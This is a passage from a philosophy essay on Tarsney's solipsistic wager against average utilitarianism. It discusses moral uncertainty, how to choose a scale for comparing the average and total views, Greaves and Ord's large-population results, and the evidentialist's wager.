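Tarsney concludes that average utilitarians can respond in three ways. They can reject their axiology, treating the wager as a refutation of it. They can keep it and adopt a special decision rule, though judging by the rules above, this will probably have serious drawbacks. Or they can accept that, on impartial grounds, the best way for them to improve the world is to be selfish.

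This last response supports selfishness only for someone who is already convinced of average utilitarianism or another axiology with the same problem. It also means accepting Ava's bad bargain with herself, which an ordinary egoist would refuse. Tarsney does not choose between the options, but thinks it would be notable in itself if an axiology couldn't be combined with the standard theory of decision-making.

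### Doubt about the average view itself

So far Ava has been sure of average utilitarianism, but few people are that sure of any axiology. Greaves and Ord argue that the impossibility theorems in population ethics should leave any honest enquirer uncertain, because every known theory has an implication that is hard to accept.

One way to handle moral uncertainty is to follow the theory one finds most probable. Greaves and Ord object that someone with only 10% credence in their favourite theory might then choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse. They prefer to maximise expected moral value, which means multiplying an option's value on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adding the results. But this requires a common scale, and the average and total views do not specify how many units of average welfare are worth one unit of total welfare.

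Suppose Ava has a 50% credence in each view. This illustration uses Tarsney's numbers, but Tarsney does not discuss the case. Two scales for comparing the views seem natural. The first gives a unit of welfare the same value on both views in a world with one inhabitant. The second does so in a world with 10¹⁸ inhabitants, which multiplies all the average view's figures by 10¹⁸.

| | Give a million units | Take one unit |
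|---|---|---|
| Total view, either scale | 10⁶ | 1 |
| Average view, one-person scale | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ |
| Average view, 10¹⁸ scale | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Even split, one-person scale | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| Even split, 10¹⁸ scale | 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁸ |

The choice of scale matters much more than Ava's credences in the two views. On the one-person scale, she should give even if her credence in the total view is as low as one in a trillion. On the other scale, she should take the unit for herself even if she is 99% sure of the total view.

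MacAskill and colleagues discuss the one-person scale and report the objection that it is biased towards the total view. On that scale, the stakes are never higher on the average view than on the total view, whatever the world's size. But the 10¹⁸ scale has the opposite bias in any smaller world, and a solipsistic world is about as small as a world could be.

Other methods for setting the scale don't resolve the matter. Greaves and Ord describe one that makes the difference between the best and worst alternatives equal on every theory. If Ava equalises the difference in expected value between her two options, they tie exactly when she splits her credence evenly between the two views. If she equalises the range of possible outcomes, which runs from 0 to 1 on the average view and from 0 to a million on the total view, she should give. A defender of expected moral value therefore needs an independent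 argument for a scale before moral uncertainty can settle what Ava should do.

### Why larger populations usually favour the total view

Greaves and Ord's main result is that, as the number of people grows, maximising expected moral value increasingly favours the total view, or a variant that counts only welfare above some critical level, even if one's credence in such views is low. This might seem to settle the question in favour of giving.

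Greaves and Ord's simplest case adds one person whose life is good but below average. Adding a person with 10 units of welfare to nine people with 100 each lowers the average by 9 and raises the total by 10. Adding the same person to nine billion people with 100 each lowers the average by only about a hundred-millionth of a unit, but still raises the total by 10. On any fixed scale for comparing the two views, a large enough population makes the loss in the average negligible relative to the gain in the total. Greaves and Ord find similar results for reducing the risk of extinction and for settling other planets.

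The result does not apply to Ava's choice. On the average view, nearly all the expected value of her selfish option comes from the possibility that she is alone, and that value doesn't shrink when the population under realism grows. If she kept the 10¹⁸ scale and learned that realism would mean 10³⁰ subjects, she should still take the unit. A larger gift could change her choice. With 10¹⁸ subjects and an even split between the views, she should give once the gift exceeds about 500 million units, half of what she would require if she were sure of the average view.

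Relying on the total view also brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, which the average view was supposed to avoid. Greaves and Ord show that someone who maximises expected moral value, with any nonzero credence in the total view and none in the critical-level variants, must act on this conclusion when the larger population is big enough. They compare this to Pascal's mugging and allow that it may be a reason to modify their approach in extreme cases, but they do not think it discredits the approach in more ordinary ones, where a credence of at least 1% in the total view seems reasonable.

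### The evidentialist's wager

Oesterheld and his co-authors published a later wager, between causal and evidential decision theory, in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2021. In that wager, the stakes are higher if the world is large. An altruist can take either box B alone or both boxes. Box A holds one dose of a life-saving cure. Box B holds ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the altruist to take only box B, and is empty otherwise. On causal decision theory, taking both boxes is better by one dose, while on evidential decision theory, taking only box B is better by about nine, because that choice is evidence that the box is full.

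If the universe contains many similar people facing similar choices, taking only box B is also evidence that they will get more doses. The stakes under evidential decision theory therefore rise with the number of such people, while the stakes under causal decision theory remain at one dose. These stakes are easier to compare than those of the average and total views, because the two decision theories can assign the same values to outcomes and differ only in the probabilities they use.

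The later wager could work against the earlier one. Suppose Ava is sure of the average view but split evenly between causal and evidential decision theory. Suppose also that, if realism is true, about 2,000 people, including her, face her choice and will decide as she does. On the evidential theory, her giving is evidence of 2,000 gifts of a million units each, which together raise the average by about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Because she is only half confident in that theory, she halves this figure, which makes giving roughly as good as taking the unit for herself. With more such people, she should give. If their number grows in proportion to the population, the evidential case for giving does not weaken as the world gets larger.
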